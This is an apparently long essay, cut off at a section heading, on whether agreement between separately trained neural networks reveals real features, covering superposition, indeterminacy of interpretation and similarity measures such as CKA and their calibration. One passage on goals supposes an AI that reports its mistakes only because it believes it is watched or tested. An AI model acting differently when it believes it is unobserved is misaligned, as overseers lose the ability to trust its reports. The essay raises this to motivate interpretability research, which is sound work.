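# Does agreement between neural networks reveal their real features? Representational convergence as evidence for a privileged decomposition

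## The claim that agreement between networks reveals their real features

An artificial neural network takes in an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on, until the last layer gives an answer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers are right often enough. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, the people who build a network can read every number inside it and still not know what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what networks do by their internal mechanisms.

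Researchers who compare separately trained neural networks often find similar things inside them, even when the networks started from different random weights or have different designs. Some infer that these shared things are real features of the networks and don't depend on who interprets them. If they are right, much might follow, including an answer to what an AI system wants. The inference has several steps, and most of the problems come from the terms the steps share, so this section starts with them.

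### One layer and its many decompositions

A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activity on a given input is a single number, which in this example can be positive or negative. A layer with two neurons produces a pair of numbers for each input, and this pair is the layer's representation of the input. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so their representations are much longer lists. In the two-neuron layer, a photograph of a cat might give (1, 1), a photograph of a car (1, −1), a photograph of both (2, 0), and a photograph of neither (0, 0).

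A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, usually as a direction in its space of possible activity. Our layer seems to have two features, "cat" in the direction (1, 1) and "car" in the direction (1, −1). The activity for the photograph with both is one unit of each, added together. This sum is a decomposition, meaning a way of splitting a network's activity or computation into parts.

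But we can also decompose the layer exactly by using the two neurons themselves as the parts. The first neuron, "cat plus car", counts how many of the two kinds of thing are in the picture. The second, "cat minus car", shows whether the picture has a cat rather than a car. The photograph with both is then two units of "cat plus car" and zero units of "cat minus car", with no error. Any two directions that do not lie on the same line would also give an exact decomposition, so there are infinitely many, and the arithmetic gives no reason to choose one over another.

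Most people feel that cat and car are the features here and that their sum and difference are mixtures. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the same pair to make the same point. It is hard to say what distinguishes a feature from a mixture, and the paper considers three working definitions of a feature. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat minus car" qualifies. The second is a property that humans can understand, but a network could rely on structure that nobody understands yet. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, by using a Fourier transform. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. The third is a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.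 Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this last definition in mind, though they admit that it is slightly circular.

The circularity matters more for our question than it did for theirs. If we define features as whatever recurs across networks, their recurrence cannot be evidence that they are real, because they recur by definition. Agreement can be evidence only if "real" means something other than recurring across networks.

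Although neurons are physically distinct parts of the network, they don't by themselves settle which features are real, because what each neuron stands for can change without changing the network's answers. Suppose a cat gives the activity (1, 1) and a car gives (1, −1), and the next layer detects cats by adding half of each neuron's number, which gives 1 whenever there is a cat and 0 otherwise. If we alter the first layer so that a cat gives (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1), and alter the next layer to read only the first neuron, the network still gives the same answer for every photograph. The neurons used to stand for the sum and the difference, but now they stand for cat and car. Elhage and colleagues show the general case, in which applying an invertible linear map M to the activity and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with different axes.

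This trick works only where the architecture treats all directions alike, as it does in the lists of numbers by which language models encode words. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes their axes special. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. A privileged *decomposition*, by contrast, is one that is correct independently of any interpreter's choices. We can tell from a network's design, before any training, whether a layer has a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but often they do not. Conversely, a layer without a privileged basis might still have one correct list of features, lying in directions unrelated to its axes.

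One reason features fail to line up with neurons may be that a network has more features than neurons. InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network stores the extra features by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen by training a very small network to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

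The pentagon makes decomposition harder still, because the sum of any arrow's two neighbours points exactly along that arrow, at about 0.62 of its length (2 cos 72°). The same pair of numbers could therefore mean that one feature is present at 62% strength or that two other features are both present at full strength. To choose, we need an assumption, such as that few features are active at once. This assumption is safe in the toy network because Elhage and colleagues made the five features themselves, which is also why they can call superposition the model's "ground truth" rather than a useful interpretation after the fact. Nobody has a list of the features for a network that learned from photographs or text.

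### Why goals come into it

Interest in a correct decomposition is partly scientific. Sharkey and colleagues treat decomposition as the first step in reverse engineering a network, before describing the parts and testing the descriptions, and they ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". The interest is also motivated by an older philosophical problem about what it is to have beliefs and goals.

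In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she does not know at all. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part". As Ali Hossein Khani explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, no observation of the speaker can show which translation is correct, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. The translator could point at an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "is the same as", and "is part of the same rabbit as" would fit the answers just as well.

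Quine argued that translation is indeterminate, meaning that several incompatible interpretations fit all the facts equally well. On his view, the translator cannot find out which one is correct because there is no fact to find. Noam Chomsky objected that in every science the evidence fits more than one theory, and we do not conclude from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is different because even a complete theory of nature would not decide between the rival translations.

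Donald Davidson, Quine's student, extended the problem from words to beliefs. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them, so what we take her to believe depends on what we take her to mean. Davidson thought this did little harm, just as we can give a temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade without doubting that temperature is real. Daniel Dennett went further in one respect. He held that a believer is just something whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that two such treatments can be equally good and better than any other. Interpretationism is the general view that to have certain beliefs and goals is to be best interpreted as having them.

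There are well-known objections to the view that meaning is indeterminate. Speakers seem to know what they mean in a way that no translator does, which is odd if there is nothing determinate to know. David Lewis set out six constraints on interpretation, including that we treat the speaker as rational and as generally truthful. He did not believe that radically different interpretations could satisfy all six perfectly. If someone found two that did, he thought, it would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

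As with meanings, we can attribute different goals to a system and still explain its behaviour if we adjust the beliefs we attribute to it. Suppose an AI system always reports its own mistakes. It may want its overseers to know the truth, or it may want their approval and believe that they would catch any lie. We could test it in a situation where nobody seems to be watching. If it still reports its mistakes, the second explanation still fits, provided we add that the system believes the situation is a test. Such additions become less plausible as they accumulate, and some of the difficulty is only a lack of evidence. But an interpretationist who accepts Dennett's point about ties has to allow that the two explanations could remain tied even given all the behavioural evidence. That tie would matter much more to someone deciding whether to trust the system than the choice between Fahrenheit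 and centigrade would.

Looking inside the system might help us choose between these interpretations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, whereas Lewis's starts from all the facts about a person as a physical system and must "solve for the rest". Those facts are mostly out of reach for people, but for a neural network we have every weight and activation. If the system believes that someone is watching under one interpretation but not the other, perhaps we can look inside and see whether the belief is there.

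But if we looked inside a network, we would see only a very long list of numbers. To find a belief in it, or the concept of being watched, we must first split the activity into meaningful parts, and even our two-neuron layer could be split in infinitely many ways. If several decompositions of a real network are equally good and suggest different beliefs, then the network's beliefs are still indeterminate after we look inside. We therefore need a privileged decomposition, and agreement between networks seems to offer one without relying on human taste.

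### Universality in "Zoom In"

The best-known claim that networks agree comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay based mostly on InceptionV1. The essay makes three claims about neural networks and calls all three speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

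Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron that fires for a curved edge at a particular orientation. They found such neurons in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and showed them in four (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). In the same four networks, they showed a less obvious feature, a detector for places where a coarse pattern meets a finely textured one, which seems to help find the edges of objects. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the usual ImageNet.

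Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that further work would have to show whether a few low-level visual features were the exception or the rule. They also warned that different features can have strongly correlated activities. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures. To establish the same for circuits, one would want to find matching features over several layers of several networks and then show that the same weight structure connects them, which they had not yet done.

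Olah and colleagues cared about universality because it affects which research is worth doing. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society. The evidence that curve detectors really detect curves came almost entirely from work on single networks. Olah and colleagues recorded how the neurons responded to synthetic curves, read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights, and then set weights by hand to reproduce it. Inferring that features are real because networks agree on them relies on universality more than they did.

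Olah and colleagues' claim is also ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that they sometimes use "feature" for something inside the network, as when weights connect features, and sometimes for something in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers. Philosophers of mind call the thing that does the representing the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. Two networks could share contents without sharing vehicles. For example, both might track dogs, one with a single direction and the other with a scattered arrangement that no linear tool would detect. Here "feature" means the property of the input, and whether two networks also encode it in the same way is a separate question.

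### The argument in four premises

We can now set out the whole inference. It is a reconstruction, and Olah and colleagues proposed only something close to its first premise.

1. **Sharing.** Separately trained networks share features.
2. **Explanation.** The best explanation of the sharing is structure that any competent learner would find, and not some cause that these particular networks have in common.
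3. **Uniqueness.** That structure singles out one decomposition of a network.
4. **Goals.** That decomposition fixes what the system wants.

It follows that what a system wants is a fact about its internals, and that no choice of interpreter could change it.

The premise that networks share representations is an empirical claim, and it has become more plausible since 2020. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review evidence that networks develop similar representations across random starting weights, architectures and training sets, and even between vision and language. The similarity grows as models get larger and better, which is the idea behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They add that how widely this holds is not fully known, and that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure. Whole spaces of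 activity might also match while individual features do not. The next three sections cover what counts as the same representation, how to measure the similarity of two spaces, and whether the same individual features recur.

The inference goes beyond the data when it explains why networks agree. Two maps of a coastline may agree because the coast has that shape, or because both mapmakers copied an older map. Networks with related architectures that learn from overlapping collections of photographs and text could likewise agree because of what they share. Simon and colleagues suggest that universal representations may ultimately come from universal structure in data. This fits the premise but does not establish it, because structure in the data might be structure in the world or only in the pictures and sentences that people happen to produce. The section on telling the structure of the world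 from shared data, architecture and tools discusses these rival explanations.

Uniqueness is easy to overlook because it sounds like a restatement of Sharing. One version of our small layer has neurons for cat and car, and the other has neurons for their sum and difference. An invertible linear map turns either one's activity into the other's, so they agree perfectly by any measure that disregards such maps. Both contain a cat direction, a car direction, a "cat plus car" direction and a "cat minus car" direction. Perfect agreement between the spaces therefore gives no reason to prefer one list of features to another. A defender needs something more, perhaps a theorem that only one list fits the data under stated assumptions, evidence that networks use the same parts in their computations, or an argument that some properties are more natural than others. Three sections bear on this: one on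 the uniqueness theorems, one on whether networks with shared features compute alike, and one on whether agreement makes a decomposition real.

The remaining claim is Goals, and Chalmers gives the reason to doubt it in one example. Suppose we know that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would not know whether the system believes it, wants it or is supposing it for the sake of argument. A list of active features, even a correct one, is therefore not enough to establish which proposition the system represents or what attitude it takes toward it. The section on going from shared features to what a system wants discusses whether a richer decomposition could be enough.

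### Similar, real, determinate

People who discuss convergence often treat three conclusions as one: that networks are similar, that their features are real, and that their goals are determinate. Similarity requires only Sharing. Agreement is evidence that features are real, in the sense of a privileged decomposition, only if Explanation and Uniqueness also hold. Determinate goals require all four premises. So even a striking new measurement of similarity supports the conclusion about goals only to the extent that we already accept the other three premises.

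A network's features could be real even if no other network shared them, just as an animal could have a unique organ. A system might also have quite definite goals without having a privileged decomposition, if every interpretation that fits it well gives it much the same goals. Lewis expected roughly this of people. He thought some rival interpretations would probably survive, but none that differed radically about what a person believes and desires. So if the four-premise argument fails, we lose one way to identify the goals of AI systems, but its failure wouldn't show that they have no definite goals.

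## Deciding what counts as the same representation

If we train a network twice from different random weights, a given layer will almost never produce the same list of numbers for the same photograph in both versions. So researchers who report that two networks have the same or similar representations have always chosen to ignore some differences, and that choice determines whether their result can tell us anything about features.

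A layer's activity can be written as a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls two such tables equivalent if a transformation from a chosen set turns one into the other. The set might contain every reordering of the columns, or every rotation. A suitable similarity measure gives the same score before and after any transformation in the set, so it cannot help us choose between decompositions that differ only by such a transformation. Choosing the set therefore requires a view about what matters in a representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) calls the problem of comparing representations "ill-defined" because it is unclear which aspects a measure should focus on.

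The usual criteria range roughly from strict to loose. We can require two networks to have the same neurons in some order, the same arrangement of points up to a rotation, the same arrangement up to an invertible linear map, the same nearest neighbours for each input, or only the same outputs.

### The same neurons in a different order

The numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If we swap two neurons and move their outgoing weights along with them, the network gives the same answers as before. One-to-one matching allows for this, and for multiplying a neuron's activity by a positive number or adding a constant to it, but not for mixing neurons together. It pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other so that the correlations are as high as possible in total, and then averages them:

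score = (1/D) × Σⱼ corr(xⱼ, y₍π(j)₎)

Here D is the number of neurons, xⱼ is the activity of neuron j in the first network over all the inputs, and π(j) is its partner in the second. A score of 1 means the networks have the same neurons, apart from such changes of scale and offset.

A close match between the neurons of separately trained networks would be striking, because training could have produced different neurons in each. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested for such a match in pairs of image classifiers that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The match was far from perfect, and it stayed nearly constant when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

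They also found that a network's accuracy depends on the axes its neurons define. In another classifier they rotated a trained layer at random, froze it and retrained the layers after it. Doing this layer by layer lowered accuracy about as much as leaving the frozen layers untrained. Yet separate training runs don't settle on the same axes. The match between networks improved considerably when Brown and colleagues gave both identical frozen early layers, which suggests that networks can share axes because they share weights.

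Even a perfect match would not show what a network's features are. An exact copy of a network matches the original in every number, and we learn nothing about its features from that. In the pentagon network of the previous section, the copy's activity would fit "one feature at 62% strength" and "two features at full strength" exactly as well as the original's does. A match between separately trained networks is better evidence because they could have differed, but it would only be evidence that training favours the matching neurons, each of which could still mix several features.

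### The same up to a rotation

A rotation turns all the points of a representation together about the origin, so the distances and angles between them stay the same. Researchers normally allow reflections too. The Procrustes method, one way to compare networks at this level, finds the rotation that brings one set of points closest to the other and measures the remaining distance.

The other way is to compare kernels. To get the inner product of two activity lists, we multiply them entry by entry and add up the results, and the kernel is the table of these for every pair of inputs. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts centered kernel alignment (CKA) among the most widely used measures. We first subtract each neuron's average activity, then compute the kernels K and L of the two networks, and then

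CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and 0 is the minimum. A rotation changes no inner product, so it cannot change the score, and multiplying all the activity by a constant cancels out.

Now take a network with two neurons and three photographs. The photograph of a cat gives (1, 0), the photograph of a car gives (0, 1), and the photograph of both gives (1, 1). A second network has the same three points turned clockwise by 45 degrees. Its cat is at (0.71, −0.71), its car at (0.71, 0.71) and its photograph of both at (1.41, 0), where 0.71 is 1/√2 and 1.41 is √2. The kernel of the first network is:

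| | cat | car | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **car** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **both** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second network, the dot product of cat with itself is ½ + ½ = 1, and the same is true of car. The dot product of cat and car is ½ − ½ = 0. The input containing both has a dot product of (1/√2 × √2) + 0 = 1 with either cat or car, and √2 × √2 = 2 with itself. The two networks' kernels are identical, so their CKA is exactly 1.

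But if we take each neuron to be a feature, our descriptions of the third photograph differ between the two networks. In the first network, two features are on, each at strength 1. In the second, one feature is on at strength 1.41 and the other is off. Any other angle would have given the same kernel and yet another description. The same problem arises with the first network alone, since we could describe it using the second one's axes.

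So agreement between kernels cannot by itself select a decomposition, however many networks agree and however closely. This limits what we can infer from the best-known work on convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) characterises a representation by its kernel and defines alignment as similarity between kernels. Its hypothesis that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality doesn't require a list of features, and deriving such a list from its evidence would take further assumptions or evidence.

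### The same up to an invertible linear map

An invertible linear map can stretch and skew the points as well as rotate them. The argument for ignoring such a map when comparing representations is that the next layer's weights could undo it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) reason in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* that two groups of neurons have learned essentially the same thing if weighted sums of each group can reproduce the other.

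Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) rests on the same idea. It finds the weighted sum of neurons in each network for which the two sums correlate most strongly, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on, and it averages the correlations. Linear regression predicts one network's activity X from the other's activity Y, using the table of weights B that gives the smallest error:

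R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Regression is lopsided, because we can stretch or skew the predictors without changing the score but can only rotate or rescale what they predict.

In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained connecting layer, usually a linear map plus a constant. If the combined network performs well, the two networks' representations are compatible up to that map. Compatibility is weaker than equivalence, because the later layers may use only part of what the early layers encode.

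Tripling the car neuron in the first network above shows how CCA differs from CKA. The photographs move to (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3), and CCA between the old and new versions is 1, while CKA falls to 0.85. If we accept CCA's looser standard, even the angle between the cat and car directions is not fixed, so all the exact decompositions of the previous section remain possible. The section on uniqueness theorems covers some results proving that certain networks must match up to an invertible linear map, a property called linear identifiability.

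Kornblith and colleagues object that this standard discards too much information. Separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions carry most of the activity, but a measure that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in their strongest directions or only in their weakest. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that the standard cannot distinguish representations in sufficiently wide layers. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and its activity lists for 500 inputs are linearly independent, a linear map can carry those 500 points to any other 500 linearly independent points, so all such representations count as the same.

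To test the measures, they trained ten copies of a small image classifier and checked, for each layer, whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with regression and at most 10.6% with plain CCA. On Transformers, the design behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had also compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and found very low similarity in almost all convolutional layers.

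These seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Wang and colleagues required weighted sums of one group of neurons to closely reproduce each neuron in the other group. CKA gives most weight to the strongest directions, and Kornblith and colleagues found that the part their networks shared had far fewer dimensions than the layers did. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about 10 of the 64 dimensions, one for each category in the data. The ladder therefore ranks standards by what they count as a perfect match, and a looser standard need not give an imperfect match a higher score. Wang and colleagues also proved that any match between groups of neurons can be broken into minimal matches, sometimes in more than one way.

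*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) still uses linear similarity to test whether two networks carry out the same algorithm, without knowing what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Comparing whole groups of networks separated the algorithms that sort the list from the ones that count. This result is useful, but it doesn't show which directions in the networks are the features.

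### The same neighbours

Huh and colleagues mainly use a measure that requires less detailed agreement. For each input, they find the ten most similar other inputs according to each network and calculate the share that the two lists have in common, ignoring order. They then average this share over about a thousand inputs. They show that CKA becomes this measure if it counts only pairs of inputs that are close together in both networks and treats all those pairs alike. For vision and language models, the trend toward agreement was clearer when they looked at few neighbours than at many.

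"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports a highest score of 0.16 out of 1 between a vision model and a language model. It describes the representations as similar but not the same, and leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise. We also need to know what two unrelated networks would score by chance, which the next section covers.

Suppose one network puts cat photographs in a tight cluster around (1, 0) and car photographs in another around (0, 1), with no photograph showing both. A second network has the same cat cluster but rotates the whole car cluster to (−1, 0). Every photograph keeps its ten nearest neighbours, so the shared-neighbour score is perfect. But the first network seems to have a cat feature and a car feature, while the second seems to have a single feature with cats at one end and cars at the other. Two networks can also match up to a linear map without sharing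 neighbours, because stretching one axis can change which inputs are closest.

### The same answers

The loosest standard compares only outputs, for example by measuring the share of inputs that two classifiers label differently. Any two accurate networks will mostly agree by this standard, since two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can differ on at most 10% of inputs.

Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks give different answers, and the final layer alone can't account for the difference, their representations must differ somewhere. But networks that give the same answers may still have quite different representations, and their answers may differ on harder inputs. Someone who relies on matching outputs has only behaviour to go on, like Quine's translator.

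### Choosing between the decompositions that remain

Agreement up to a rotation, or anything looser, is compatible with many decompositions, so a defender of the inference has to add a criterion to choose among them. Three criteria are common, and each favours cat and car in some version of our example.

One such assumption is sparsity, which says that few features are active at once. It is plausible because most pictures show only a few kinds of things. But suppose a collection has ten photographs of a cat or a car alone and eight of both. Describing them all takes 26 active features with cat and car, and 28 with the rotated pair, so cat and car are sparser. If we add up the strengths of the features instead of counting them, the total is 26 for cat and car and about 25.5 for the rotated pair, so the rotated pair is sparser. With twelve photographs of both instead of eight, the rotated pair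 is sparser by either measure. The network is the same in every case, so a defender of sparsity has to explain why a particular measure, applied to a particular collection, picks out the real features.

Another criterion is non-negativity, meaning that a feature can be absent but can't have a negative value. This rules out every perpendicular pair except cat and car. The rotated pair fails because the cat photograph scores −0.71 on one of the two. But some properties do seem to have two sides. Klabunde and colleagues mention representations of words in which an axis runs from "bright" to "dark", and a negative value there is meaningful.

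The most promising criterion may be causal role, on which the real parts are the ones the rest of the network uses. The kernel doesn't show which parts these are, because it leaves out the weights of later layers. Two networks with identical kernels could use different directions, one to detect whether a picture contains a cat and the other to count the objects in it. Causal evidence may not leave a single answer either, since Sun and Toneva cite work showing that the same circuit can fit several algorithms and the same algorithm can fit several circuits.

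The criterion we choose determines which parts of a network we identify. Finding the same parts in different networks adds support for that decomposition if the criterion could have identified different parts in each. If the networks agree only because we applied the same criterion to all of them, the agreement may be a result of our choice.

### Reading a claim of convergence

A few questions help when a paper reports that networks have converged:

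- Which transformations does the measure disregard? If it disregards rotations, the result is about whole spaces and cannot identify individual features.
- How many inputs did the researchers use, compared with the number of neurons? A perfect match up to a linear map means little if there were more neurons than inputs.
- Which layers did they compare? Huh and colleagues, for instance, try every pair of layers when they compare vision with language and keep the highest score.
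- What would two unrelated networks have scored?
- If the paper names particular features, what criterion picked them out, and would another reasonable criterion have picked the same ones?

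## Measuring how similar two representation spaces are

Comparing kernels can show whether two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way, though not which directions in a network are its features. If the arrangements aren't similar, the first premise of the argument from agreement is in doubt. The best-known claim that they are is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that networks with different training data, different objectives and even different modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows. This section covers the measurements, and later sections take up the mathematical argument for the hypothesis, its proposed causes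 and its philosophical reading.

### The evidence for convergence

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by how well they did on a varied set of visual tasks, then used the shared-neighbour score from the previous section to measure similarity within each group on photographs from Places-365. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few.

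The second experiment compared vision models with language models, which is harder because vision models cannot process text and most language models cannot process pictures. Huh and colleagues gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. A vision model and a language model agree to the extent that when the vision model places two pictures close together, the language model also places their captions close together.

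Language models' agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well they predicted text. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. But even the pair that agreed most scored only 0.16 out of 1.

Later work supplied support that doesn't depend on how we read a similarity score. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that similar passages get similar lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), translated between the spaces of such models without paired data, meaning they didn't know any passage's position in both spaces. They relied on cycle-consistency, the requirement that a point translated into the other space and back should return to where it started. This probably wouldn't work if the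 two spaces had unrelated shapes. However, the models all process text, so the result doesn't show whether image and text models arrive at similar spaces. Other researchers have matched images to text without pairs, but Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that such results come from restricted settings, such as image collections with only a hundred categories, and don't carry over to realistic data.

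### What two unrelated networks would score

To interpret a shared-neighbour score of 0.16, we need the null baseline, the score that two unrelated representations would get by chance. With 1,024 items, each item has 1,023 possible neighbours, and the score compares its ten nearest in each network. If the two sets of ten are unrelated, each neighbour in the first set has a 10/1,023 chance of being in the second, so the expected score is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues' best pair therefore scores about 16 times chance, which is real agreement, though far from identity.

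For centered kernel alignment (CKA), the baseline can be much higher, and it depends on the networks' width, meaning their number of neurons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows why. CKA is a fraction whose numerator is, up to a constant that cancels, the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. If the networks are unrelated, the true covariances are all zero, but estimates from a finite number of inputs are not exactly zero, and their squares are all positive.

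To see how large they are, take one neuron from each network, with activities xᵢ and yᵢ on n inputs. Suppose all these numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimated covariance is

c = (1/(n − 1)) × (Σ xᵢyᵢ − (1/n) × Σ xᵢ × Σ yᵢ)

When we square the bracket, we get three terms, and we can average each of them:

- The square of Σ xᵢyᵢ averages n, because products that involve two different inputs average zero and the n others average 1.
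- The cross term averages −(2/n) × n = −2.
- The square of the last part averages (1/n²) × n × n = 1.

The total is n − 1. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives an average of 1/(n − 1) for c². If the networks have d_x and d_y neurons, there are d_x × d_y pairs of neurons, so the whole sum averages

d_x d_y / (n − 1)

This grows with the width of either network, although the networks have nothing in common.

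The bottom line of the fraction grows as well, but not fast enough to cancel the effect. Suppose both networks have d neurons. Each network's covariance with itself contains d real variances of about 1, plus roughly d²/n of the same chance covariance. The score of two unrelated networks is then about

(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two tables of random numbers have a similarity score of about 0.43 if each has 768 neurons and about 0.75 if each has 3,072. With 100,000 inputs, the narrower pair would score below 0.01. Real models have different baselines because their neurons are correlated, which makes a network behave as if it were narrower. But Gröger and colleagues found that the baseline also rises with width in vision models tested on the same 1,024 images.

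Width also inflates the score of networks that do have something in common. Suppose half the variance of every neuron comes from a signal that two networks share, so that their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. If we keep the number of inputs fixed and make the networks wider, the measured CKA approaches 1.

The way researchers choose layers can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers often try every pair and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 32 layers offer 384 pairs, while networks with 40 and 80 layers offer 3,200. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. This bound grows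 slowly, but larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so both effects inflate scores when researchers test whether larger models agree more.

### Calibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the baseline instead of calculating it. They leave each network's activity unchanged but shuffle the pairing, so that picture 7 might now go with caption 403. This removes only the link between the two networks and preserves their widths, the correlations among their neurons and the spread of their activity. They shuffle the pairing and recompute the similarity at least 200 times.

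Next they sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and find a threshold τ near the top. With 200 shuffles and the usual 5% level, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the original score. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

Calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.60 with some vision model and a larger one has 0.80. If the thresholds are 0.43 and 0.75, close to the chance scores we worked out above for the two widths, the calibrated scores are 0.17/0.57 ≈ 0.30 for the small model and 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 for the larger one. The shared-neighbour score has a much lower baseline, so calibration hardly affects it. Even with a threshold of 0.02, Huh and colleagues' 0.16 would only fall to 0.14.

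When researchers report the highest score over many pairs of layers, they have to calibrate that highest score. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle identically to all the layers, recompute the score of every pair and keep the maximum. They then compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. They confirmed with random data that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gives deeper networks an advantage.

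They then repeated the image-and-caption experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models, again with 1,024 items. The widest representations had eight times as many neurons as items. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores, before and after calibration, with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, before | Correlation with ability, after |
|---|---|---|
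| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the evidence that whole spaces become more alike as models improve therefore came from how researchers measured similarity. Gröger and colleagues conclude that this global convergence "largely disappears". That is fair for the corrected version of CKA, where no trend remains, but for ordinary linear CKA there is still a weaker correlation of 0.45. The corrected version began with a correlation of 0.65 even though it already allows for width, which suggests that much of that trend came from the search over layers.

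After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance on both CKA and shared neighbours. Agreement under CKA no longer grew systematically with model size, but the growth in shared neighbours was almost unchanged.

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. They tested whether the distances to those neighbours also match, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to points that are very close together. Its raw scores were near 1, but calibration brought them down to about zero. So a vision model given a picture of a harbour and a language model given its caption may place it nearest to the same few items, but at different distances. The new hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because two spaces can have the same neighbours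 without the same geometry, as the rotated car cluster showed earlier.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

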